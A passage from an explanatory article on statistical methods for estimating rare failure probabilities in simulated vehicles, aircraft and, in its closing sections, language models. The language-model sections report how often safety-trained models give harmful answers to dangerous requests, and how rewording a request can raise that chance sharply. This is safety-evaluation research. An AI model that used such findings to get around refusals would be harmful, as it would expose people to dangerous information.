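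The last check uses failures from other sources, such as earlier tests or accident reports. Kruse and colleagues use a related measure, coverage, which is the share of known failures with at least one generated test nearby. For the F-16, coverage was 4% for the ordinary cross-entropy method and 58% for the version that used the flow. Coverage can detect missing modes, but it requires a representative set of known failures. Kruse and colleagues had one because they could run 10 million plain simulations. For a system that fails once in a million scenarios, collecting such a set would take as many tests as importance sampling is meant to save.

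### Guarantees for a finite number of tests

One precaution is to draw part of the tests from the target distribution itself. This is called defensive importance sampling. If a share α of the tests comes from a distribution that favours failures and the rest from the target, no weight can exceed

W = 1/(1 − α)

With an even split, the largest possible weight is 2, so a single unexpected collision can't push the estimate to nearly 1.

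Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to derive an upper bound on the failure probability for any number of tests. With confidence 1 − β, P is at most

P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

V is the sample variance of the weighted results. (The theorem as printed puts the last term under the root, but the proof gives this form.) The bound holds even if the test distribution leaves out some failure modes, because the tests from the target distribution cover the remainder.

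They tried the bound on two simulated systems. The first was a car braking behind another. They calculated a supposedly safe set of starting conditions assuming the car could brake at 8 m/s², then simulated it braking at only 3 m/s². It collided from 0.845% of the starting conditions, and the bound approached this value faster than a standard bound from plain sampling. The second was a drone required to stay within a range of heights, which failed in about 1.37% of simulations. With a million tests and 99.9999% confidence, the new bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The drone's learned failure region had missed some failures, so they drew only 15% of the tests from it.

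For much rarer failures, the last term of the bound becomes a problem. At 95% confidence it is at least 8.6/N, because W can't be less than 1, whereas a plain test with no failures gives a bound of about 3/n. Supporting the suburban figure of 3.97 × 10⁻⁶ would take over 2 million weighted tests even with the best test distribution, and over 4 million with an even split, compared with 755,000 plain tests if none fail.

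If half of the 10,000 tests in the missed-mode example came from ordinary suburban operation, the estimate would usually still be about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. The 95% bound would be about 0.17%, more than 400 times the true value. This bound correctly reflects how little 10,000 tests can guarantee, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to release the car. Corso, Kim and colleagues also found that defensive sampling didn't improve their pendulum estimates, and they suggest this is because the tests from the target distribution never produced a failure.

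### Counting every doubtful scenario as a failure

Deliberately enlarging the failure region is another way to avoid underestimates. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that importance sampling can underestimate a rare failure probability without any sign of the error in the results, and proposes estimating an upper bound instead. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) develops the approach for systems whose internal logic is unknown.

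The method assumes that making a dangerous scenario harsher never makes it safe. So if the system passes a test, it would also pass in every milder scenario. A neural network learns a region that contains every scenario that the tests haven't shown to be safe, and importance sampling estimates the probability of that region. Since the region contains all the failures, its probability is at least the failure probability P.

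The assumption is plausible for quantities such as how hard the car in front brakes, but it can be wrong for learned systems. A car might recognise a pedestrian who runs into the road but miss one who stands still. If it passed the test with the running pedestrian, the milder scenario would wrongly be counted as safe, and the upper bound could be too low.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) compares these upper bounds with a direct estimate called deep importance sampling. For this estimate, a neural network learns the failure region without enlarging it. An optimisation program then finds the region's most likely points, called dominating points, and the testers sample around them. In one experiment, a simulated automated car drove with one vehicle cutting in ahead and another following closely behind. In the other, random noise changed the pixels of traffic-sign images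 until a classifier misread them.

| Method | Tests for 20% error, driving | Estimate ÷ reference | Tests for 10% error, signs | Estimate ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 431,000 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
| Deep importance sampling | 179,000 | 1.01 | 419,000 | 1.02 |
| Upper bound | 32,000 | 5.3 | 118,000 | 14.3 |
| Upper bound, refined in rounds | 40,000 | 2.5 | 199,000 | 9.5 |

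Plain sampling therefore needed 2.4 times as many tests as deep importance sampling for driving and 43 times as many for traffic signs. These counts exclude the search for the dominating points, which took 72 hours for the signs. The search stopped after 100 points, although the paper says the full number is much larger, so it may have missed a failure mode. The close agreement for traffic signs is also less certain because, according to the paper, the reference came from a million plain tests. At the error rate implied by the 18.2 million tests in the table, a million tests would contain only five or six misread signs.

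The upper bounds reached the required precision with fewer tests, but they estimated a quantity larger than the failure probability. An upper bound that is 14 times too high can still support a release if it falls below the acceptable failure probability. But it can't show which of two similar cars is safer, because the excess may differ between them.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing resembles importance sampling but has a different aim, which is to find likely disturbances that make a system fail. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results. The program chooses a disturbance at each time step and gets a higher reward for disturbances that are more likely in operation. If the run ends without a failure, the program is penalized, and the penalty is larger the further the system stayed from failing.

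*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a commercial planner, the software that chooses a truck's path. Torc Robotics supported the work and employs three of its authors. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while random noise shifted where the planner perceived that vehicle to be.

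They also tested diffusion-based failure sampling, which starts with random noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and trains a generative model to produce more like them. The method then repeats these steps.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | Not comparable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
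| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The percentages measure how efficiently each method finds collisions. Neither estimates how often the truck would collide, because the study doesn't weight the collisions by their probability in operation. Only the plain sampling result bounds the failure probability under the noise model. It found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15% if the runs were independent. This bound doesn't apply to real trucks, because the noise represents the largest errors a sensor specification would allow, and the team didn't measure the errors of real sensors.

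The collisions found by adaptive stress testing were much less likely than those found by diffusion-based sampling (last column). They also tended to follow one pattern, so the high yield didn't mean many different faults. Diffusion-based sampling found only nine collisions, but they were more varied. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. Those five may be more useful to an engineer repairing the software than hundreds of near-identical collisions.

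Searches can also improve an estimate. Testers can calculate the importance weight that each failure they find would have under their test distribution. In the missed-mode example where one test in 10,000 came from the other two classes, a single collision found in heavy rain would have a weight of 9,999. The testers would then know that their estimate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ was unreliable, and they could add similar scenarios to the test distribution and rerun the tests.

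## Reaching rare failures in stages, and with surrogate models

Importance sampling needs a test distribution that reaches every important kind of failure. Subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, avoids the need to design one by breaking a rare failure into a series of more common steps and estimating the probability of each. Testers can also save effort by running a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the system's pass-or-fail behaviour, instead of a slow simulator.

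### Subset simulation

The method needs a score g(x) for how close the system came to failing in scenario x, such as the smallest gap to another road user. A score of zero or less is a failure. Testers set a falling series of levels g₁, g₂ and so on, ending at zero, and write the failure probability as a product:

P = Pr(g ≤ g₁) × Pr(g ≤ g₂ given g ≤ g₁) × … × Pr(g ≤ 0 given g ≤ g_T₋₁)

Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe the standard procedure:

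1. Testers draw N scenarios from the target distribution and run the system through each.
2. They set the next level so that a fixed share of the scenarios, between 10% and 30%, reaches it, and keep those scenarios.
3. They generate new scenarios from the ones they kept until they again have N, all at or below the level.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the next level would be zero or lower. They then count the share of scenarios that fail and multiply all the shares together.

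Testers generate the new scenarios with Markov chain Monte Carlo. They make a small random change to a scenario and run the system again. If the changed scenario doesn't reach the level, they reject it and count the old one again. If it does, they accept it with a probability that depends on how common it is in operation compared with the old one. Over many steps, the scenarios that reach the level appear in the same proportions as they do in operation, so the results need no importance weights.

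In the earlier example of ordinary driving, the invented car collides if the car in front brakes more than 4.75 standard deviations harder than average, which has a probability of one in a million. If a tenth of the scenarios at each stage reach the next level, six levels are enough, because 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. The levels are at about 1.3, 2.3, 3.1, 3.7, 4.3 and 4.75 standard deviations. Testers don't need to know these values in advance, because the scores determine them.

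López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, give a common approximation for the relative error when level i has conditional probability pᵢ:

√[(1 − p₁)/(p₁N) + (1 − p₂)/(p₂N) + … ]

With 1,000 scenarios per level, each of the six terms is 0.009. They add up to 0.054, whose square root is about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million scenarios for the same precision, compared with 6,000 here.

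### Why the real error is larger

The 23% was calculated as if all scenarios were independent, but testers make each new scenario by slightly changing an old one. With 1,000 scenarios a level, they keep 100 and extend each into a chain of ten. Suppose the results within a chain have an average correlation of 0.3. The formula for groups of related tests then multiplies the variance of each level after the first by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the relative error rises from 23% to 42%. Levels also depend on one another. If the scenarios kept at the second level happen to be unusually similar, the scenarios generated from them will be too. The approximation leaves this out, as López and Azarbahram point out.

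Kanjilal and Bect measured how much the estimates actually varied on a mathematical test problem with a failure probability of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. They used 1,000 scenarios at each level and kept a fifth of them each time. The formula for independent scenarios gives a relative error of about 18%, but over 10,000 repetitions the estimates had a relative standard deviation of 102%. The failures lay in four separate regions, and the chains didn't reach all of them. This didn't make the estimates too low, because the four regions were equally important. The method still needed only 9,000 simulations, while plain sampling would have needed about 720,000 to be as accurate.

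### Scores that lead the wrong way

The score has to guide the search towards failure. López and Azarbahram require it to move towards failure on average, though not in every run. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that the scenarios with the worst scores may not have the worst real outcomes. For example, if testers score the invented car by its distance from the vehicle in front, the levels will select scenarios with hard braking, and the testers will learn little about pedestrians.

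A better score wouldn't fully solve this problem. A thousand suburban scenarios have only about a 10% chance of including a person stepping out, and small changes to a braking scenario won't add one. Testers can avoid this by running the method separately in each class, then adding up the results, weighting each class's result by its share.

Separate failure regions can also mislead the search within a class. In another problem by Kanjilal and Bect, the system fails if a quantity A exceeds 4 or a quantity B exceeds 5, both measured in standard deviations above their averages. A accounts for over 99% of the failure probability, but raising B to 2 brings the score as close to failure as raising A to 3.7. The levels therefore keep scenarios with a high B and lose those with a high A.

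With 500 scenarios a level, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of nearly 80, and most estimates were far too low. The average over 10,000 runs was almost exactly right because a few very high estimates offset the low ones. The relative standard deviation was 290%, while for plain sampling with the same number of simulations it would have been about 260%.

Kanjilal and Bect's own method sets separate levels for different directions in the space of scenarios, so that one direction can't crowd out the others. This reduced the typical error to a factor of about three when the directions separated A from B, but hardly helped when they divided the space badly. Testers who don't know where the failures are may not know how to divide the space.

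Subset simulation gets no guidance from a score that jumps suddenly from safe to failed. Suppose a car stays two metres away from every pedestrian it detects and hits those it fails to detect. The smallest distance to a pedestrian then doesn't show when the car almost failed to detect someone. The practitioners who worked with Song and colleagues have seen systems partly or entirely miss pedestrians because of the colour of their clothing. The perception software's confidence in each detection might be a more useful score, if it falls gradually before a missed detection. If the only score is pass or fail, there are no intermediate levels, and subset simulation becomes plain sampling.

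### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard levels with a gradual penalty. At stage k, they sample scenarios in proportion to

ρₖ(x) = p(x) exp(−βₖ max(0, g(x)))

Failures keep their full probability, and other scenarios lose more of theirs the further they are from failing. The strength of the penalty, βₖ, starts at zero and rises at each stage, so the samples move gradually from ordinary operation to failures.

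Each stage has a total probability Zₖ, the integral of ρₖ. The ratio Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ plays the role of a level probability, and the method estimates it using scenarios from both stages:

Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = (average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over stage k − 1) / (average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over stage k)

Multiplying these ratios by the share of failures in the last stage gives the failure probability. The estimate is more precise when neighbouring stages overlap, so the method uses normalizing flows to map each stage to a similar bell-shaped distribution. It also uses the slope of the score to find changes that bring a scenario closer to failure.

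The table compares typical relative errors over ten trials, calculated as the square roots of the paper's mean squared errors. Each method had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulations depending on the problem. For the racing agents, the errors include only the scatter between trials.

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
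|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical test | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Earlier researchers had formally verified the hill-climbing car's neural-network controller for a range of starting positions, but only when the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, and the controller sometimes failed. The failures formed a very irregular region, and splitting did worse there than plain sampling.

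The two racing agents had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but AttentionAgentRacer was about 2.6 times as likely to do extremely badly. That ratio is uncertain because the reference values came from 2 million plain simulations, which would have contained only about 50 such failures for AttentionAgentRacer and 19 for the other agent.

Neural bridge sampling is less useful for more common failures. In the mathematical test, plain sampling was more efficient for failure probabilities above about one in a thousand. The method also takes the scenario distribution as given, and Sinha and colleagues warn that a mismatch between that distribution and real operation could lead to overconfidence.

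### Two cars changing lanes

If a simulator can pause and copy a run, testers don't need Markov chain Monte Carlo. They save each run when it reaches a level, make copies, and continue each copy with fresh random noise. If no run reaches the next level, the estimate is zero. With 100 runs and a level that only one run in a hundred reaches, this happens 37% of the time.

*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to two self-driving cars moving into the same middle lane from opposite sides. One car could notice the other and, after a random delay, turn back if the predicted time to collision was 10 seconds or less. Six nested ellipses around each car defined the levels. The innermost ellipse just enclosed the car, and the outermost was twice as large. A run reached a level when the two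 cars' matching ellipses touched, and counted as a collision when the innermost ones did.

The estimated collision probability depended on the size of the awareness area, which sets how close the cars had to be before one noticed the other. Making this area about 10% longer and wider cut the estimate from 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁷. Each estimate was the average of 100 repetitions with 100 runs per level. Plain sampling gave similar results for the two smallest areas, 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, and zero for the other three.

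The zeros may be inconsistent with the staged estimates. The paper doesn't clearly state the number of plain runs, but the two non-zero results would fit a million runs with 180 and 79 collisions. For the third area, the staged estimate is 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, so a million plain runs should have produced about eight collisions, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 2,000. Either there were fewer plain runs or the staged estimate is too high. The study also used equations of motion and a simple steering controller, not learned driving software.

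The practitioners in the review by Song and colleagues said they already use techniques like subset simulation, but named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation. In the comparison by Sinha and colleagues, however, splitting worked well on rocket landings with 100 wind parameters and badly on racetracks with 24, so the number of parameters isn't the only obstacle. How smoothly the score leads towards failure probably matters too. The practitioners also found it unclear which parameters published studies had varied, so it's hard to judge whether a method would work on their own scenarios.

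### Fitting a surrogate model

Staged methods still need thousands of simulations, and one simulated race took Sinha and colleagues up to a minute. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that sampling methods generally assume a simulator that needs little compute. When each test needs a lot, testers can run a few hundred tests and fit a surrogate model to the results, then use it to predict the results of the remaining tests.

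Bayesian Safety Validation, by Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, uses a Gaussian process as its surrogate. This is a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure for each scenario and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round, the method chooses three new tests, runs the real system on them and refits the surrogate:

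- Exploration picks the scenario where the surrogate is most uncertain.
- Boundary refinement picks a scenario where the predicted chance of failure is near 50%, which is the predicted edge of a failure region.
- Failure sampling draws a scenario at random from the predicted failure regions, in proportion to how often it occurs in operation.

Exploration and boundary refinement favour common scenarios at first, but this preference fades over the rounds so that they eventually cover the whole range. For a system that always gives the same result in the same scenario, the final estimate is

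P̂ = [p(x₁)ĝ(x₁) + … + p(x_n)ĝ(x_n)] / [p(x₁) + … + p(x_n)]

Here ĝ(x) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 if not, and the n points form a grid over the scenarios. The team used a grid of 500 by 500 points, which needs 250,000 surrogate predictions but no further tests of the real system. The same spacing with six parameters would take more than 10¹⁶ points, so problems with more parameters need a different way to choose the points.

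They applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in images from an aircraft's camera. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and counted a missed runway as a failure. The method found 571 failures in 999 tests and estimated the failure probability at 5.8 × 10⁻³. At that rate, plain sampling would have found about six failures in 999 tests. Nobody knows the true value for this network, though about 17,000 plain simulations could have estimated it to within roughly 10%. The aircraft company Xwing funded the work and employed two of the authors, who reported that the company was using the method to supplement US certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

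The method needs a different estimate if the same scenario sometimes fails and sometimes doesn't. Moss and colleagues tested this case on a simulated agent that has to find its position and stop at a target. The agent never stopped in about 41 of 100,000 plain samples, which gives a failure probability of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. Their method found failures in about 9% of its tests and gave a steadier estimate than plain sampling, with fewer tests. Here they used the surrogate to choose the tests but calculated the estimate from the real results, corrected with importance weights.

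### How surrogate errors affect the estimate

When the estimate comes from the surrogate's predictions, its error is

P̂ − P = Pr(false alarm) − Pr(missed failure)

Both probabilities refer to the target distribution. A false alarm is a safe scenario that the surrogate predicts will fail. The two kinds of error can cancel out, so an accurate total doesn't prove that the surrogate has located the failures correctly.

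Moss and colleagues compared their method of choosing tests with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads tests evenly over the range of each parameter. Each method used 999 tests on three problems with known answers. "Agreement" in the table is the share of the whole scenario space where the surrogate and the real system give the same result.

| Problem | Agreement, evenly spread | Error in P | Agreement, chosen tests | Error in P |
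|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure region | 99.2% | 45% | 99.98% | 0.7% |
| Two square regions | 99.1% | 24% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Three curved regions | 98.6% | 10% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

A surrogate can therefore be right about 99.2% of the scenario space and still give a failure probability that is 45% off, because the failure probability depends on how often each part of the space occurs, while the 99.2% figure weights every part equally.

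When failures are rare, a small error in the position of the boundary can greatly change the estimated failure probability. If a surrogate puts the invented car's braking limit at 4.65 standard deviations instead of 4.75, the estimate is about 60% too high. If it puts the limit at 4.85, the estimate is about 40% too low. Evaluating the surrogate at more points wouldn't reduce either error.

Surrogates can also miss a failure region entirely. On the problem with two square regions, Moss and colleagues tried each rule alone with 90 tests. Boundary refinement alone gave an average error of 94%, even though the surrogate agreed with the real system across 96% of the space. Exploration alone gave 4.4%, and all three rules together gave 3.6%. To look for missed regions, testers can run the real system on new scenarios where the surrogate predicts no failures, then use importance weights to correct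 the estimate for any disagreements.

### Reusing results for a new scenario distribution

A surrogate is easy to reuse with a new scenario distribution because the distribution enters the estimate only through the values p(xᵢ). Suppose drivers in a new area brake one standard deviation harder on average. With the boundary still at 4.75, the invented car's failure probability in ordinary driving rises from 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, and testers can calculate this without another simulation. But the tests were chosen partly by how common the scenarios were under the old distribution, so the surrogate may be wrong about scenarios that are common under the new one but received few tests.

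The level probabilities from subset simulation can't be reused in this way, because each one describes how often scenarios reach a level under the old distribution. The failing scenarios from the last level can be more useful. If they represent all the failures in their correct proportions, then

P_new = P_old × average of p_new(x)/p_old(x) over the failing scenarios

As in importance sampling, a few very large ratios can dominate this average. The average also leaves out failures that the search missed or that were impossible under the old distribution.

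| Stored result | Usable without new simulations? |
|---|---|
| Fitted surrogate | Yes, where the tests covered the scenarios that are now common |
| Individual test results with their sampling probabilities | Yes, with new importance weights |
| Failing scenarios and the old failure probability | Yes, if they represent all the failures that matter |
| Level probabilities alone | No |
| Normalizing flows from neural bridge sampling | No, but they can help choose new tests |

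None of these results can account for a condition that the tests never varied. The runway detector's surrogate depends only on angle and distance, so it can be adapted to an airport with steeper approaches but not to one with more fog.

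## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

When people use a language model, both the query it receives and the answer it gives are random. Most models build an answer by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the same query can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. A test can therefore miss harmful answers if it samples too few answers to each query to catch the rare ones, or if it leaves out the queries that lead to them.

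### Which query, and which answer

The elicitation probability of a query, e(x), is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a specified behaviour, such as giving dangerous information. It takes the place of F(x) in the formula for failure probability, so the overall rate is the average of e(x) over the queries that users send:

P = ∫ e(x) p(x) dx

Suppose 0.01% of queries have an elicitation probability of 1%, and the rest almost never produce a harmful answer. The overall rate of harmful answers is then about one in a million. (Both percentages are the same as for a person stepping out in the invented suburb.) A test of 1,000 random queries has about a 90% chance of including none from the risky group, and in that case sampling more answers per query won't reveal the problem. If testers sample only one answer per query, they have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a harmful one.

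A model in which every query has a one-in-a-million elicitation probability would have the same overall rate. But someone who found a risky query for the first model and sent it 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, compared with 0.01% with any query sent 100 times to the second model.

If testers sample m answers to each of N queries, the variance of the estimated rate is

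(1/N) [Var(e) + E[e(1 − e)]/m]

The first term comes from differences between queries and the second from sampling the answers. In the example, the first is about 10⁻⁸ and the second about 10⁻⁶/m. With one answer per query, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million queries. With 100 answers per query, it takes 2 million queries but 200 million answers. If testers knew each query's elicitation probability exactly, they would need a million queries, about 100 of them from the risky group. Repeated sampling therefore helps when queries are scarce, but reducing the total computation requires a more efficient way to estimate small elicitation probabilities.

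### What single answers miss

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test with one answer per request can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, none of them worded to get around a model's safeguards. For each request, they first generated one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers. They used another language model to judge which answers were harmful.

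| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | At least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. But the second column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests whose answers were all harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge wrongly flags fewer than one harmless answer in 10,000, at least among Olmo's answers.

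The team also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings changed the estimated elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers relatively quickly. It couldn't confirm estimates as small as 5 × 10⁻¹², and that figure may be too low if the method missed the most likely harmful answers. Even so, an elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording, so a scenario distribution for a language model has to include the different ways users phrase a request.

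### Early experiments on small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem in which only the query was random. They took a model's most probable next token as its output, so the same input always gave the same output. Inputs came from eight precisely defined distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. The task was to estimate how often a model would output one particular token.

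The models were small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution and selected output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls, so that plain sampling would usually produce none of the selected tokens.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, guided by a search for inputs that made the chosen token more likely. Two others extrapolated from activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce its output. The better of these two splits the final activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations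 that would produce the token.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The measure penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, giving a score of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Importance sampling did best, followed by the method of combining activations. A simpler extrapolation was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

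These scores make all the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Wu and Hilton first rescaled the estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose probabilities they knew. Testers of a new model wouldn't have such tokens. The reference values for the rarest tokens are also uncertain, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

Despite the results, Wu and Hilton saw a reason to keep working on extrapolation, because importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the behaviour, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output from a secure cryptographic hash function, but we can easily work out the probability of that output by treating the function's output as random. The experiments didn't cover harmful behaviour that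 takes more than one token, or inputs that resemble real queries.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk of a large deployment from a few hundred or thousand queries. Their method uses elicitation probabilities that are too small to produce a harmful answer during the test but still show how close each query came. It converts each one into a score:

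ψ = −ln(−ln e)

The score rises with e and spreads out very small values. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. This straight line describes the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard shapes in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

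ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, but this form follows from its own equation for the tail.) Converting ψ(n) back gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln e by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The factor is then two thirds, and the forecast continues as follows.

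| One query in | Has an elicitation probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 (forecast) |

The same curve gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries gets one answer:

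1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_n)

This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. In the earlier example, no query has an elicitation probability above 1%, but 500,000 queries have about a 39% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, the team measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of one informative word in it, because this can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities. The table shows the average forecast errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

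| Forecast | Queries in the test | Queries in deployment | Error, line through highest scores | Error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | Up to 100,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

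An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000, averaged on the log scale. Some of these errors hardly matter in practice, because many of the probabilities were below 10⁻¹⁰, and predicting 10⁻²⁰ instead of 10⁻²⁵ wouldn't affect a decision about release.

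The specific-answer measure is also narrower than the risk itself, since the same information can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a relevant keyword. They chose substances for which the highest elicitation probability in the first 100 queries was below 50%. The average forecast error was only 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 50%.

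Jones and colleagues tested changes in the number of queries but not in their kind. The method also hasn't been tested on the billions of queries that a real deployment receives. Jones and colleagues suggest that the line could extend that far, but this assumes that it stays straight well beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

### Forecasts that are too high or too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 conference paper, analyses the error of this forecast and finds that it tends to be too high in the typical case, which is the safer direction. If the test lacks a rare, high-risk group of queries that appears in deployment, the forecast can instead be too low. A later version of the work, by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separates the error in the highest deployment score into three main parts:

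forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

The rank term comes from estimating how rare the test's highest scores are. With M test queries, the method assumes that one query in M + 1 would exceed the highest score. The average on the logarithmic scale used for the fit is rarer, about one in 1.8 × M. The fitted line therefore makes risk rise too quickly with the number of queries, and the forecast tends to be too high. This is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose method underestimated the highest elicitation probability only 34% of the time.

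The curvature term arises if the true tail isn't straight. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line as queries become rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

The occupancy term appears when the test includes no queries from a rare group. In the earlier example, 1,000 test queries usually include none from the risky 0.01%, so the line describes only ordinary queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries would include about ten risky ones. A better forecasting formula wouldn't help if ordinary queries carry no information about the risky group.

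Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts that carried a label for toxic content, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecasts underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, even though the test and deployment prompts came from the same collection. In one example, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050. They chose this example to show a large error, but eight of 40 such sets of prompts had larger underestimates. Developers therefore can't count on the tendency towards high forecasts as a safety margin.

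### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error:

loss = w₁(forecast₁ − actual₁)² + w₂(forecast₂ − actual₂)² + …

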